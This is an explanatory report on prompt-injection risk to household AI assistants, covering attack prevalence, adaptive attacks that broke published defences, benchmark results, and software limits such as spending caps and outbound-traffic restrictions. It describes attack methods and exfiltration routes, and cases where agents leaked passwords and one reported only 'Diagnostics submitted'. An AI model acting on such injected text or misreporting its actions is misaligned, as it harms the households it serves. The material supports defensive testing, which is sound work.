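These studies measure what happens during an attack, but the household's risk also depends on how often attacks occur. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that stores 2 to 3 billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. Its researchers looked for known injection phrases, used Gemini to discard harmless matches such as articles about prompt injection, and checked the rest by hand.

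Most of what Google found was fairly tame. Some site owners had planted pranks, some wanted AI summaries to promote their business, and others were trying to keep AI systems away. A smaller number of pages had instructions to steal data or delete the user's files, but these were crude and looked mostly like experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so it is unclear how many pages that is. Forcepoint reported its own examples from live pages the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

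Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages from the October 2025 archive, or about one page in 124,000. Site operators had placed about 80% of the injections themselves. With finds from two other search services included, 54 templates accounted for 95% of all the injections, so most were copies of a few well-known forms.

Both studies probably undercount hostile text because they searched for typical wording, and would have missed the fake electricity offer, which contains none. They also covered public pages, where an attacker has to wait for an AI system to visit, whereas a criminal can email chosen victims directly. The tolerance calculation's figure of 1 hostile message in 1,000 for a private inbox is therefore still a guess.

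### Whether anyone can eliminate the problem

OpenAI considers prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, unlikely ever to be fully solved. Gavish, of Google's security team, similarly writes that it isn't a problem you solve and move on from. These admissions are more credible because both companies sell assistants and would benefit from a more optimistic answer, but neither offers a proof.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns about prompt injection because language models don't separate instructions from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the Centre's technical director for platforms research, calls the models "inherently confusable" for this reason. The argument applies to current language models, so a different kind of system might not have this weakness.

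Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make an argument that would apply to any decision-maker, including a human bookkeeper. Suppose an electricity company offers a real discount in one case, and a criminal copies the offer perfectly in another. The assistant sees the same thing in both cases, so it must pay with the same probability, p. It then falls for the fraud with probability p and misses the genuine discount with probability 1 − p, so it can't reduce one error without increasing the other.

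The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that such pairs of situations always exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this depends on what the assistant can verify. Their attack usually relied on a forged message from the user, which software could have exposed by checking a record of the user's real messages. The assistant could also have checked the discount on the company's website. They reply that attackers can keep inventing new situations, while each method of verification covers only some of them. That seems right for an assistant with an open-ended task, because it will regularly encounter claims that nobody planned for.

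If these arguments are correct, a provider can't require an assistant to resist every attack before releasing it. But they don't show how often attacks will succeed. An assistant that falls for half of all attacks and one that falls for one in a million are both imperfect, but only the first is obviously unfit to handle money.

The arguments also don't show that the damage must be large. Suppose the assistant receives 100 discount offers that it can't verify. One is a fraud that would cost $2,000, and the other 99 would each save $12. Accepting them all would save $1,188 but lose $2,000, so the assistant should decline them or ask the owner. With a $400 cap on each purchase, accepting them all would leave the household $788 better off, even though the model is no better at recognizing fraud. If criminals noticed and made ten of the 100 offers fraudulent, the household would lose up to $4,000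 and save only $1,080, so the assistant should decline again.

David C recommends limits of this kind, enforced by ordinary software that an attacker can't manipulate with words. He also likes the rule that a model's powers should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under this rule, an assistant that has just read a stranger's email couldn't spend the owner's money, because the stranger can't. The rule would have stopped the electricity payment, but it would also stop the assistant from accepting a genuine offer from a new broadband company without asking the owner.

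Even good limits leave some harm possible. A list of approved payees would stop payments to a criminal, but a persuasive sales agent at an approved company could still talk the assistant into a poor two-year contract. OpenAI advises against broad instructions, such as asking an agent to review your email and take whatever action is needed, because they make manipulation easier. "Keep my household bills low" is about as broad. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. The household might accept that risk for the electricity bill but not let the assistant change the landline, because the grandmother's alarm depends on it.

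## Testing resistance to manipulation

No provider can promise that its assistant will resist every attack, so a household needs an estimate of how often attacks succeed. That estimate depends heavily on how hard the tester tries. An outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with its automatic safety check switched on, and none succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for that setup, and it succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of tries, as Heaton recounts in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (2026).

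To get a more realistic estimate, the tester can reuse the fake household from the reliability tests and add a determined attacker.

### Describing the attacker

Before writing any attacks, the tester decides what the attacker wants, what he knows, what he can reach and how many tries he gets.

The goal has to be specific enough to check. A program can check whether any money went to an account outside the approved list, or whether any part of the sister's medical email reached an outsider, but "make the assistant misbehave" is too vague to test.

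A stranger may know only the owner's email address, while a more serious criminal will buy a subscription to the same assistant and practise on it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) advise companies to go further and tell human testers about every defence in the system. They also distinguish attackers who can see a model's internal workings from those who see only its output. Someone attacking dots sees only output, but if a household runs OpenClaw on an open-weight model, an attacker could download the same model and study its internal workings.

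An attacker might reach the assistant through a single email, a web page, a shared file or an add-on skill. Attack success rates differ a lot between these routes, so each is worth testing separately.

The tester also has to set how many tries the attacker gets and what the attacker learns after each one. For example, the contextual attacks that succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios had up to 15 tries with detailed feedback.

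### Placing attacks in ordinary work

In a realistic test, the user makes an innocent request, such as "pay this month's electricity bill", and the attack is in something the assistant would read anyway. For example, the tester might put a fake discount offer among 30 ordinary messages on the day the bill is due.

Tests should also give the assistant a working history. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the conversation in eight financial cases. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 50% of the time in 10-turn conversations and 77.5% in 64-turn ones. Eight cases are very few, but the result suggests that testing an assistant with an empty history could make it look safer than it is.

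The log should show whether the assistant actually read the attack. If it never opened the email, the run is no evidence of resistance.

As in the reliability tests, the score should depend on what happened in the accounts, because replies can hide a successful attack or suggest harm where there was none. In one case in *ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026), an agent sent passwords to an outside server and reported only "Diagnostics submitted". Some tests count an attack as successful if the model prints a set phrase such as "Hacked", which would do the household no harm. The tester should also record harmful actions that the assistant attempted but a safeguard stopped, so that the provider knows which part of the system prevented the loss.

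An assistant that does nothing resists every attack, so the tester has to measure useful work as well. The tester needs three figures: the share of tasks completed without attacks, the share completed correctly despite an attack, and the attack success rate. The test should also include harmless messages that resemble attacks, such as a genuine request for a meter reading, so that an assistant can't score well by ignoring all its mail.

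Ma and colleagues measured both resistance to manipulation and the ability to complete harmless tasks. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, were about equally resistant to attacks designed for agents. The attacks succeeded at least once in three runs in 15.2% of cases against GPT-5.4 and 16.7% against GLM-5.1. But GLM-5.1 completed 94.6% of harmless tasks and GPT-5.4 only 85.0%, so on these figures GLM-5.1 would be the better assistant.

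A weak assistant may also resist an attack because it can't do what the attacker asks. If it can't fill in the form on the fake payment page, for example, an upgraded version could still send the household's money. To check for this, the tester can give the same instruction while acting as the user in the fake household, and see whether the assistant can follow it.

### Counting attempts and scenarios

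The attack success rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeed. A scenario is one task combined with one attacker's goal, and the rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the allowed attempts succeeds.

Suppose a tester makes ten attempts to manipulate the assistant in each of 20 scenarios, and ten of the 200 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 5%. The share of scenarios with at least one success is also 5% if all ten successes came in one scenario, but 50% if they came in ten different scenarios.

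If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 14% after 15 attempts and 63% after 100. A persistent attacker can therefore be likely to succeed even when the success rate per attempt is low.

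Real attack attempts aren't independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and security weaknesses. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The most likely explanation is that attackers succeeded quickly in some scenarios and failed in others no matter what they tried.

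An attacker who sees why one email failed can write a better one. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li let AI attackers revise their attacks over 15 rounds in 21 scenarios. Depending on the model under attack, the attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 8.3–19.0% of the time over all 15 rounds. Fifteen independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 14% of the time, so the 19.0% figure suggests that the attackers improved as they went.

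The outcomes of attempts on different households are also correlated, because every copy of the assistant runs on the same model. The rate per attempt is the right one for estimating average losses, but the rate per scenario better indicates whether a criminal who practises first will find an email worth sending to everybody.

### AgentDojo and the limits of fixed attacks

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks written in advance. In an adaptive test, the attacker designs the attack for the particular defence and revises it after each failure. Static tests take little effort to run and use the same attacks on every model, so they are convenient for comparing versions of an assistant.

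AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, became one of the most widely used tests of prompt injection. It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel service and a bank. Its original version had 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 629 security cases. Each security case combines a user task with an attacker's goal and hides the attacker's instructions in data that a tool returns. Programs then check the simulated accounts to see whether the assistant completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. AgentDojo measures how many user tasks the assistant completes with and without attacks, so an assistant can't pass by refusing everything.

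Debenedetti and colleagues designed their benchmark so that researchers could add new attacks, but developers have often reported results only for the attacks supplied with it. A low success rate for those attacks is now weak evidence that a model resists manipulation, because they are public and a developer can train a model to resist them without making it resist much else. Ma and colleagues point out that the agents also use a fixed set of tools and remember nothing between sessions. The test therefore can't detect a false memory that causes harm a month later.

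Other tests have also stopped separating the best models. *GPT-Red* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models score near the maximum on the commonly used robustness tests. A bad score on an old test is still informative, since an assistant that falls for attacks anyone can look up isn't ready to pay bills.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The clearest evidence against relying on static tests comes from Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Earlier, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed eight defences, each more than half the time.

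The basic method is a loop. The attacker proposes several versions of an attack, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the best ones to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- A gradient attack uses the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes in wording would help. They found this unreliable for language models.
- A reinforcement-learning attack trains a second model to write attacks and rewards it when they work.
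- A search attack keeps the most successful texts and has a language model write variations on them, much as a breeder selects plants.
- In an online contest, more than 500 people wrote attacks themselves.

The table gives the automated results. Ten of the defences target prompt injection. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly defend against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers from a model.

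| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Scan text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
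| PIGuard | Scans text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Reruns the model with a harmless request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |
| RPO | Adds wording chosen to block jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |

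On AgentDojo's supplied attacks, MetaSecAlign had let through only 2%, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1%.

One successful attack shows why repeating the user's request to the assistant doesn't help much. The attack presented the attacker's task as an access check that the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user had asked. A household assistant might receive an email saying that the electricity payment can't go through until the account is confirmed on another page. Reminding the assistant to pay the bill only gives it another reason to complete the check.

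There are good reasons not to take 95% as a forecast for a household. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. Their search attack on the detectors also used each detector's confidence score, which a criminal attacking a commercial assistant normally couldn't see. They also acknowledge that detectors can stop crude attacks, and most of the injections found on public web pages seem to be crude. But even an expensive attack could be worthwhile if the resulting email works on thousands of households.

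Nasr and colleagues note that image-recognition models became meaningfully more robust only when developers generated new attacks during training, instead of using a fixed collection. Developers of language models can do the same, and OpenAI now does. The defences in the study were mostly add-ons to older models, so newer models trained this way might fail less often. Even so, the study shows that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is very weak evidence of resistance.

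### Tests on personal assistants

Three studies from 2026 attacked OpenClaw, which is easier to test than a commercial assistant because anyone can run it on their own computer.

| Test | Attack cases | Models | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASB | 131 skills, five styles of attack | 3 | 34.2–66.8% without defences |
| ClawSafety | 120 | 5 | 40.0–75.0% |
| ASEval, older attacks | 786 | 11 | 4.2–45.3% |
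| ASEval, attacks designed for agents | 726 | 11 | 15.2–77.7% |

In *From Assistant to Double Agent*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) present the Personalized Agent Security Bench (PASB). They collected 131 risky skills from OpenClaw's public registry, including ones for sending email, transferring money and paying invoices. In each test, the result of the agent's first step contained an instruction to use one of these skills, and the attack succeeded if the agent did so.

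In PASB, repeating the user's request after the untrusted text cut the attack success rate to between 10.5% and 22.0%. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues had already beaten the same defence more than 95% of the time, although on different models and tasks. PASB used fixed attack templates, so its lower figures may be a poor guide to the success rate of an attacker who revises his emails. It tested three models from 2024 and measured normal activity by whether the agent used any tool, not whether it completed the user's task.

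*ClawSafety* comes closer to real use. Its 120 cases are set in realistic workplaces, such as a finance office and a medical practice, with files, colleagues and an email archive. The attacker controls one skill file, one email from an apparently trusted sender or one web page. The agent has usually done more than 40 turns of ordinary work before it encounters the attack.

Attacks succeeded least often against Sonnet 4.6 (40% of cases) and most often against GPT-5.1 (75%). The channel the attack came through mattered about as much as the model. On Sonnet 4.6, attacks succeeded 55% of the time through skills, 45% through email and 20% through web pages. The email result is worrying for a household assistant, which spends much of its time reading email.

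The 40% average also combines very different results for different kinds of harm. Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded passwords or took a destructive action, but it leaked data in 65% of the cases designed to cause a leak. An owner who worries most about the assistant leaking her sister's letter would learn more from the 65% figure than from the average.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the harness also affects safety, because the rate for Sonnet 4.6 rose from 40.0% in OpenClaw to 48.6% in a simpler harness called Nanobot. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the two harnesses may not have been tested on the same cases. The percentages for Nanobot are consistent with 24 cases per channel, whereas those for OpenClaw are consistent with 40.

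*ASEval* is the largest of the three, with 1,512 attack cases and 742 harmless ones. Language models wrote the tasks and the attacks. Some attacks were older tricks used against chatbots, while others were designed for agents, such as splitting a harmful program into innocent-looking pieces and having the agent assemble them.

Averaged over the 11 models, the attacks designed for agents succeeded in 47.4% of cases, but that figure would be misleading for the household because it includes attacks in the user's own messages. Attacks that arrived once, in a file, web page or other tool result, succeeded in only 13.6% of cases. Attacks spread over several turns, through user messages or tool results, succeeded in 51.3%.

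In one multi-turn case, the user asked the agent to read a previous administrator's notes and remember the team's conventions. The notes recommended including full passwords in documentation. All 11 agents saved this advice and later put the passwords into a welcome document for a new colleague. A test that ended when the agent finished reading the notes would have recorded no harm.

Two studies tested practically the same version of OpenClaw against attacks through outside content, but one found a success rate of 13.6% and the other found 40–75%. Differences in the attacks and models may explain the gap. Wei and colleagues refined their attacks against leading models and placed many of them in sources that the agent had reason to trust, while Ma and colleagues generated theirs automatically and tested different models.

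The two studies also counted successful attacks differently. Both ran each case three times, but Wei and colleagues counted an attack only if it worked in most of the runs, while the main results from Ma and colleagues count it if it worked at least once. An attack with a one-in-three chance of working on each run would count as successful in about 26% of cases under the majority rule and 70% under the at-least-once rule. If it had to work in all three runs, the figure would be under 4%.

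These studies are strong evidence that personal assistants can be easy to manipulate, but they can't show how easy the current products are to manipulate. None of them tested dots, Muse or Gemini as customers receive them, and newer models have replaced most of the ones they used.

### Published results for newer models

Developers and outside testers have published more recent figures, mostly for models rather than complete assistants.

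| Model | Attack success | Tries allowed | Safeguards | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a computer | 17.8% | 1 | Off | Anthropic |
| Same | 78.6% | 200 | Off | Anthropic |
| Same | 57.1% | 200 | On | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 1 | Unclear | Published by Anthropic, on a Gray Swan test |
| Same | 2.0% | 15 | Unclear | Same |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | 15 | Unclear | Same |
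| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 15 | Unclear | Same |
| Claude Opus 5, in a browser | 0% of 129 scenarios | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 15 | Unclear | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | 15 | Unclear | Gray Swan |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 15 | Unclear | Gray Swan |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% | 15 | Unclear | Gray Swan |

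SuperAlign took the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's own tests. The Opus 5, Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol figures are from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The browser result is from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. According to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), OpenAI reported the GPT-6 Sol result as 97.13% resistance. The last four rows are from a tracker that Gray Swan launched in December, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

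Some comparisons within the table are reasonable. Opus 5, Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol were given the same test, with the same number of tries for the attacker, and the gap between 2% and 20% is too large to dismiss. The safeguards on Opus 4.6 evidently helped, but an attacker with 200 tries could still succeed in more than half of the scenarios.

Sorting the whole column would be a mistake, though, because Opus 4.6 would rank above or below GPT-5.6 Sol depending on whether its figure for one try or for 200 was used. The type of work matters just as much. SuperAlign reports that no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded within 200 tries in a restricted coding environment, but that attacks succeeded in most scenarios when the same model controlled a computer through its screen. Sources can also describe the same result differently. The Decoder presents the 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for Opus 4.5 as results from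 a general benchmark, while VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* describes them as results for coding.

The choice of attacks can also favour one model. In the study by Jain and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, at 8.3% and 11.1%. But in one scenario, attackers succeeded 60% of the time against Opus 4.6 and only 7% of the time against GPT-5.4, and the ranking of the models varied widely between scenarios. A tester who chose more scenarios like that one would have made GPT-5.4 look much safer.

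Gray Swan's July result for Opus 5 can't simply be added to its December tracker. The Gemini 4 models came first in the tracker, with Claude models close behind. Opus 5's 2.0% in July was lower than either Gemini figure, so it should have come first if the tracker had included it on the same test with the same settings.

Commercial interests are another reason for caution. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Anthropic helped Gray Swan and two government bodies develop the test on which Opus 5 beat its rivals. The test covers 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings, but it also developed 12 of the tracker's 17 tests with Nvidia. Nvidia's model did worst on prompt injection, so there is no sign that the partnership helped it there.

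In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor claims to have the only known test in which attacks succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon. That conflicts with Gray Swan's 2.5% attack success rate, and PromptArmor has an interest in its test looking the toughest.

Even the best figures are far from the tolerance worked out earlier for the household. With 11 manipulation attempts a year, Opus 5's 0.2% per attempt would mean about 22 takeovers per 1,000 user-years, compared with a target of one. The real rate could be much lower, because most criminals write worse attacks than Gray Swan's, or higher, if someone with a good attack sends it to everyone. The calculation also assumes that nothing outside the model stops the harm.

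### Contests and automated attackers

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A public contest brings in people with very different ideas, and so far they have been hard to replace. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the contestants together broke all of a selected set of scenarios and defences, while the automated search broke 69% of them.

Contest results are difficult to turn into a rate. Contestants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, but we can't conclude that Spotlighting is weaker without knowing how many people attacked each defense and for how long. A contest also has to attract skilled attackers. If the prize is small and nobody wins, the system may be secure, or the experts may not have entered.

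Tests with automated attackers are easier to repeat. OpenAI has trained a model called GPT-Red to find weaknesses in its other models. The training used self-play, in which a model improves by competing against other models or copies of itself. A provider could run an attacker like this against every new version of an assistant, which would be impractical with 500 people.

An assistant trained against one attacker may learn to resist only that attacker's style. If OpenAI trains a model on GPT-Red's attacks and then tests it with GPT-Red, the score will partly measure how well the model has learned GPT-Red's style of attack. An attacker that the developer did not use in training would give a fairer result, and several would be better still. Jain and colleagues found that three AI attackers together discovered up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone.

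A provider would do best to use automated attackers for every version and human experts before important releases. It can also run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find new attacks after release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 has separate sections under prompt injection on outside red-teaming, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty.

### What a reported rate must state

"Blocks 99% of attacks" is not enough information to decide whether an assistant should have a payment card. A reported rate counts as evidence only if it also states:

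- the exact version of the model and harness, and which safeguards were on
- what the attacker wanted, knew and could control
- whether the attacks were fixed or adapted to this system, and what feedback the attacker received
- the number of scenarios, the tries allowed in each, and the rates per attempt and per scenario
- which harmful actions counted as a success, and who or what judged them
- how much useful work the assistant did, with and without attacks
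- who ran the test, who paid for it, and whether the developer had trained on the same attacks

The raw counts matter too, because the uncertainty in a rate depends on the number of tests behind it.

For the household, a provider might report that an outside firm attacked the current version, with its normal safeguards on, in 200 email and bill-paying tasks. The attackers knew how the safeguards worked, could send email and edit one web page, and made 15 attempts at each task, with feedback after every attempt. Of the 3,000 attempts, 40 succeeded (1.3%), and these occurred in 14 of the tasks (7%). The assistant leaked private mail in ten of those tasks and paid the attacker in the other four. It completed 82% of the tasks when it was not under attack and 78% when it was.

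Using the same invented test, the provider could advertise that its assistant blocks 98.7% of attacks. Readers would learn only from the fuller version that a persistent attacker succeeded in one task in 14, and that most of the damage was to private mail, which a spending cap does not protect.

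## Security limits enforced outside the model

Some attacks on the model will succeed, so the household also needs to know what an attacker could do next. Much of that depends on ordinary software. Chen and colleagues distinguish the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. If the model attempts to pay a criminal $5,000, for example, a card with a $400 limit will decline the payment.

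The Frontier Model Forum calls limits like this deterministic controls, because a fixed rule produces the same result every time. It contrasts them with probabilistic controls such as detectors, which catch some attacks and miss others.

Deterministic controls are also easier to test, because the tester doesn't need to find an email that fools the model. The tester can remove the model, type its requests by hand, and see what the rest of the system allows. A limit that holds against every request the tester could type will also hold against an email, since an email can at most control which requests the model makes. A single request that gets past the limit is enough to refute it, but failing to find one is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on the tester's skill and time.

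### A separate machine for each user

A hosted assistant runs in a data centre alongside other customers' assistants. The provider must prevent anything running for one user from reaching another user's data or the provider's systems. Providers usually do this with a virtual machine, software that behaves like a separate computer. Meta gives each Muse user a virtual machine. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own cloud computer.

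Muse also has a barrier inside the virtual machine. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta designed the system assuming the agent may be under attack. The agent and its tools run in a closed compartment, while the safety checks and stored passwords are outside it. An attacker with administrator rights inside the compartment would not have those rights over the rest of the machine.

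To test this, the tester opens two accounts, puts a uniquely named file in one, takes full control of the other, and tries to read the file from there. The tester should also try to connect to the provider's internal databases.

In the weeks before launch, Meta's engineers found several flaws in these barriers, at least one of which could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive company databases. Koebler (2026) reports this in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, drawing on internal posts and an unnamed Meta source. Meta began urgent repairs on 27 August, less than two weeks before the release, and reduced the number of internal systems and network addresses that the agents could reach. The source called some of the protections "half-baked", while a Meta spokesperson said the company was proud of its work on safety.

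An attacker may be able to reach private data without breaking out of an isolated environment. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* describes a program that trusted any request with a certain label, because only local software was supposed to be able to add it. After Meta moved the system to a new setup, outside requests could carry the label too. A researcher used this to reach conversations and access tokens on test machines belonging to Meta staff. Meta fixed the flaw about four months before launch. The case shows why a provider should repeat the isolation test after every infrastructure change.

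Isolation protects other users and the provider, but it does little to protect a household whose own assistant has been manipulated, because the attacker is already inside the machine that holds the household's mail.

### Passwords the model can use but not see

If an assistant can read the bank password, an attacker can make it reveal the password and then log in from anywhere for months. Letting the assistant use the password without seeing it limits the attacker's access to the time he controls the assistant.

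*Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant*, a newsletter article about Muse, describes how Meta keeps real credentials from the model. A separate program holds the passwords and access tokens (codes that apps use instead of passwords). The model receives only placeholders, and the real credential replaces the placeholder as the request goes out to the website.

A tester can check the claim that the model never sees a real password by using a random 30-character password that exists nowhere else. After the assistant has logged in with it, the tester searches the model's text, memory and files for the string. A single match refutes the claim. The tester should then make the assistant send the password's stand-in to a website that the tester controls. If the real password arrives there, an attacker could obtain it even though the model hasn't seen it.

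Hiding the password doesn't protect an account that is already signed in, though. Since 2 December, dots have been able to log in to websites with saved passwords once the user approves. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies. An injection that arrives an hour after the approval can still use the account if the session is open.

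An inbox also contains credentials that nobody saved on purpose, such as one-time passcodes. Muse filters these out of emails, but eWEEK reports that a researcher earned $90,000 by showing that specially formatted text could get past the filter. A thief with those codes might be able to reset the passwords of accounts that the household never connected to the assistant.

### Restrictions on outgoing traffic

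To steal the sister's medical email, an attacker has to get it out of the machine. The strongest protection is a fixed list of places where data may be sent.

Meta claims that nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless a separate program called Sentinel approves it, and that Sentinel asks the user for permission when needed. According to Sheasha, Muse can't override Sentinel. However, Muse might still be able to persuade Sentinel to approve something harmful. Meta describes Sentinel as an agent, which suggests that a model makes at least some of its decisions, and a model may approve a harmful request that looks routine.

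The same is true of OpenAI's separate check before dots act, since the reviewer is another model. It can catch many of the first model's mistakes, but an email that fools one model may also fool the other. Testers should therefore measure the reviewer's error rate under adaptive attack, as for any other detector.

Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, is closer to a fixed limit. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls*, it restricts ChatGPT's access to the web and outside services to keep stolen data from leaving, rather than trying to catch the malicious prompt. Data could still leave through the apps, and the actions within them, that business administrators choose to keep available in this mode, an option described in OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*.

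Some developers also stop agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already in a public index, according to the Frontier Model Forum. This blocks attempts to leak an account number by adding it to a web address, because the resulting address is new and so isn't in the index.

To test these limits, a tester puts a fake account number in the household's mail, takes control of the assistant, and tries to send the number to an outside computer. The tester should try sending it through web addresses, calendar invitations, images in shared documents, and the lookups that turn a website's name into a numeric address. Splitting the number into pieces or encoding it may get it past a filter that looks for the exact digits.

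Even a perfect list of permitted destinations doesn't prevent leaks to those destinations. The assistant could paste the medical email into the water company's complaint form, or send it to an approved friend whose account a criminal has taken over. Restrictions on outgoing data also don't stop an attacker from deleting the household's mail.

### Spending caps and one-time cards

A spending cap is a security limit only if the card issuer or payment service enforces it. If the owner only tells the assistant to spend no more than $50, an attacker can try to manipulate the assistant into spending more.

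A tester with control of the assistant should try to exceed the spending cap through edge cases. For example, ten orders of $45 placed at the same moment may all go through if the system checks the balance for each one before recording the other nine. The tester should also try refunds, foreign currencies and subscriptions that renew next month.

When Muse pays through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe, Link generates a one-time card number for the purchase, so the shop never receives the user's real card details. The tester should try to charge the number twice, at another shop, and for more than the approved amount. If all three attempts fail, a thief who steals the number from the shop's records can't use it.

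But the card doesn't verify that the shop is honest. If the assistant pays $140 on a fake electricity payment page, the criminal needs to charge the card only once. The purchase protections Meta lists cover lost or damaged items, price drops and returns, so they wouldn't help the household much here. A cap on one card also doesn't limit other cards that shops have already saved.

### Read-only access

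The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* describes dots' read-only background mode. The strength of such a limit depends on what enforces it. If the mail service has given the assistant an access key that permits only reading, the service will reject any attempt to send a message. If the key also permits sending, and the assistant has only been instructed not to send, the limit depends on the model following that instruction.

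To check whether read-only mode is enforced outside the model, the tester can try to send an email with the key the assistant uses in that mode. The tester should also look for read actions that change something. Opening a link in an email can confirm a subscription, and loading an image can reveal to the sender that somebody has opened the message.

Meta similarly lets users choose whether Muse can only read their email or also send it. Either way, an attacker can use the reading phase to plant a false memory and wait until the assistant can do more. The owner may also act on a bad recommendation herself.

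### Tamper-resistant logs

An owner who finds an unfamiliar charge needs a log that an attacker couldn't have edited. The software that carries out the agent's actions should therefore write the log and store it where the agent can't access it.

A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function H turns any text into a short code, and it is practically impossible to find another text with the same code. The code for each log entry is calculated from the entry and the previous code:

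**codeₙ = H(codeₙ₋₁, entryₙ)**

Changing the record of Monday's payment would change every code after it. If the provider deposits the latest code with an outside organization every hour, even the provider can't rewrite anything older than the last deposit without detection.

The tester should try to edit and delete log entries while controlling the agent. The tester should also perform 20 known actions and count how many appear, because a log that can't be altered may still be incomplete. Meta promises Muse users a complete audit trail of what the agent has done and plans to do, but its launch announcement doesn't explain how Meta protects the trail from changes. OpenAI offers businesses a separate log that covers app use, shared data and connected sources.

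A log doesn't prevent anything. It might accurately record that the assistant paid $140 for electricity, but the owner would still have to notice that the payee was wrong.

### Vetting of add-ons

The assistant should load only add-ons that somebody has reviewed, in exactly the version they reviewed. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers route outside tools through directories of vetted tools and also let users add their own, which users can first try in a sandbox without real data. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* describes such a directory for businesses, where administrators control which apps their staff can use.

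A tester can change one line in the description of an approved add-on and see whether the assistant still loads it. They can also submit a new add-on whose description requires the customer's account number in every search and see whether the reviewers object.

Software can enforce the version check reliably, but the review depends on judgement, and a reviewer can miss a well-hidden trick. An add-on that works exactly as its reviewers expected can also deliver hostile content, such as when a comparison site's add-on passes on an offer planted by an attacker.

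### Company claims and outside checks

Most of what is known about the design of Muse and dots comes from Meta and OpenAI themselves. These accounts are useful because they are specific enough to test, but they aren't evidence that the protections work.

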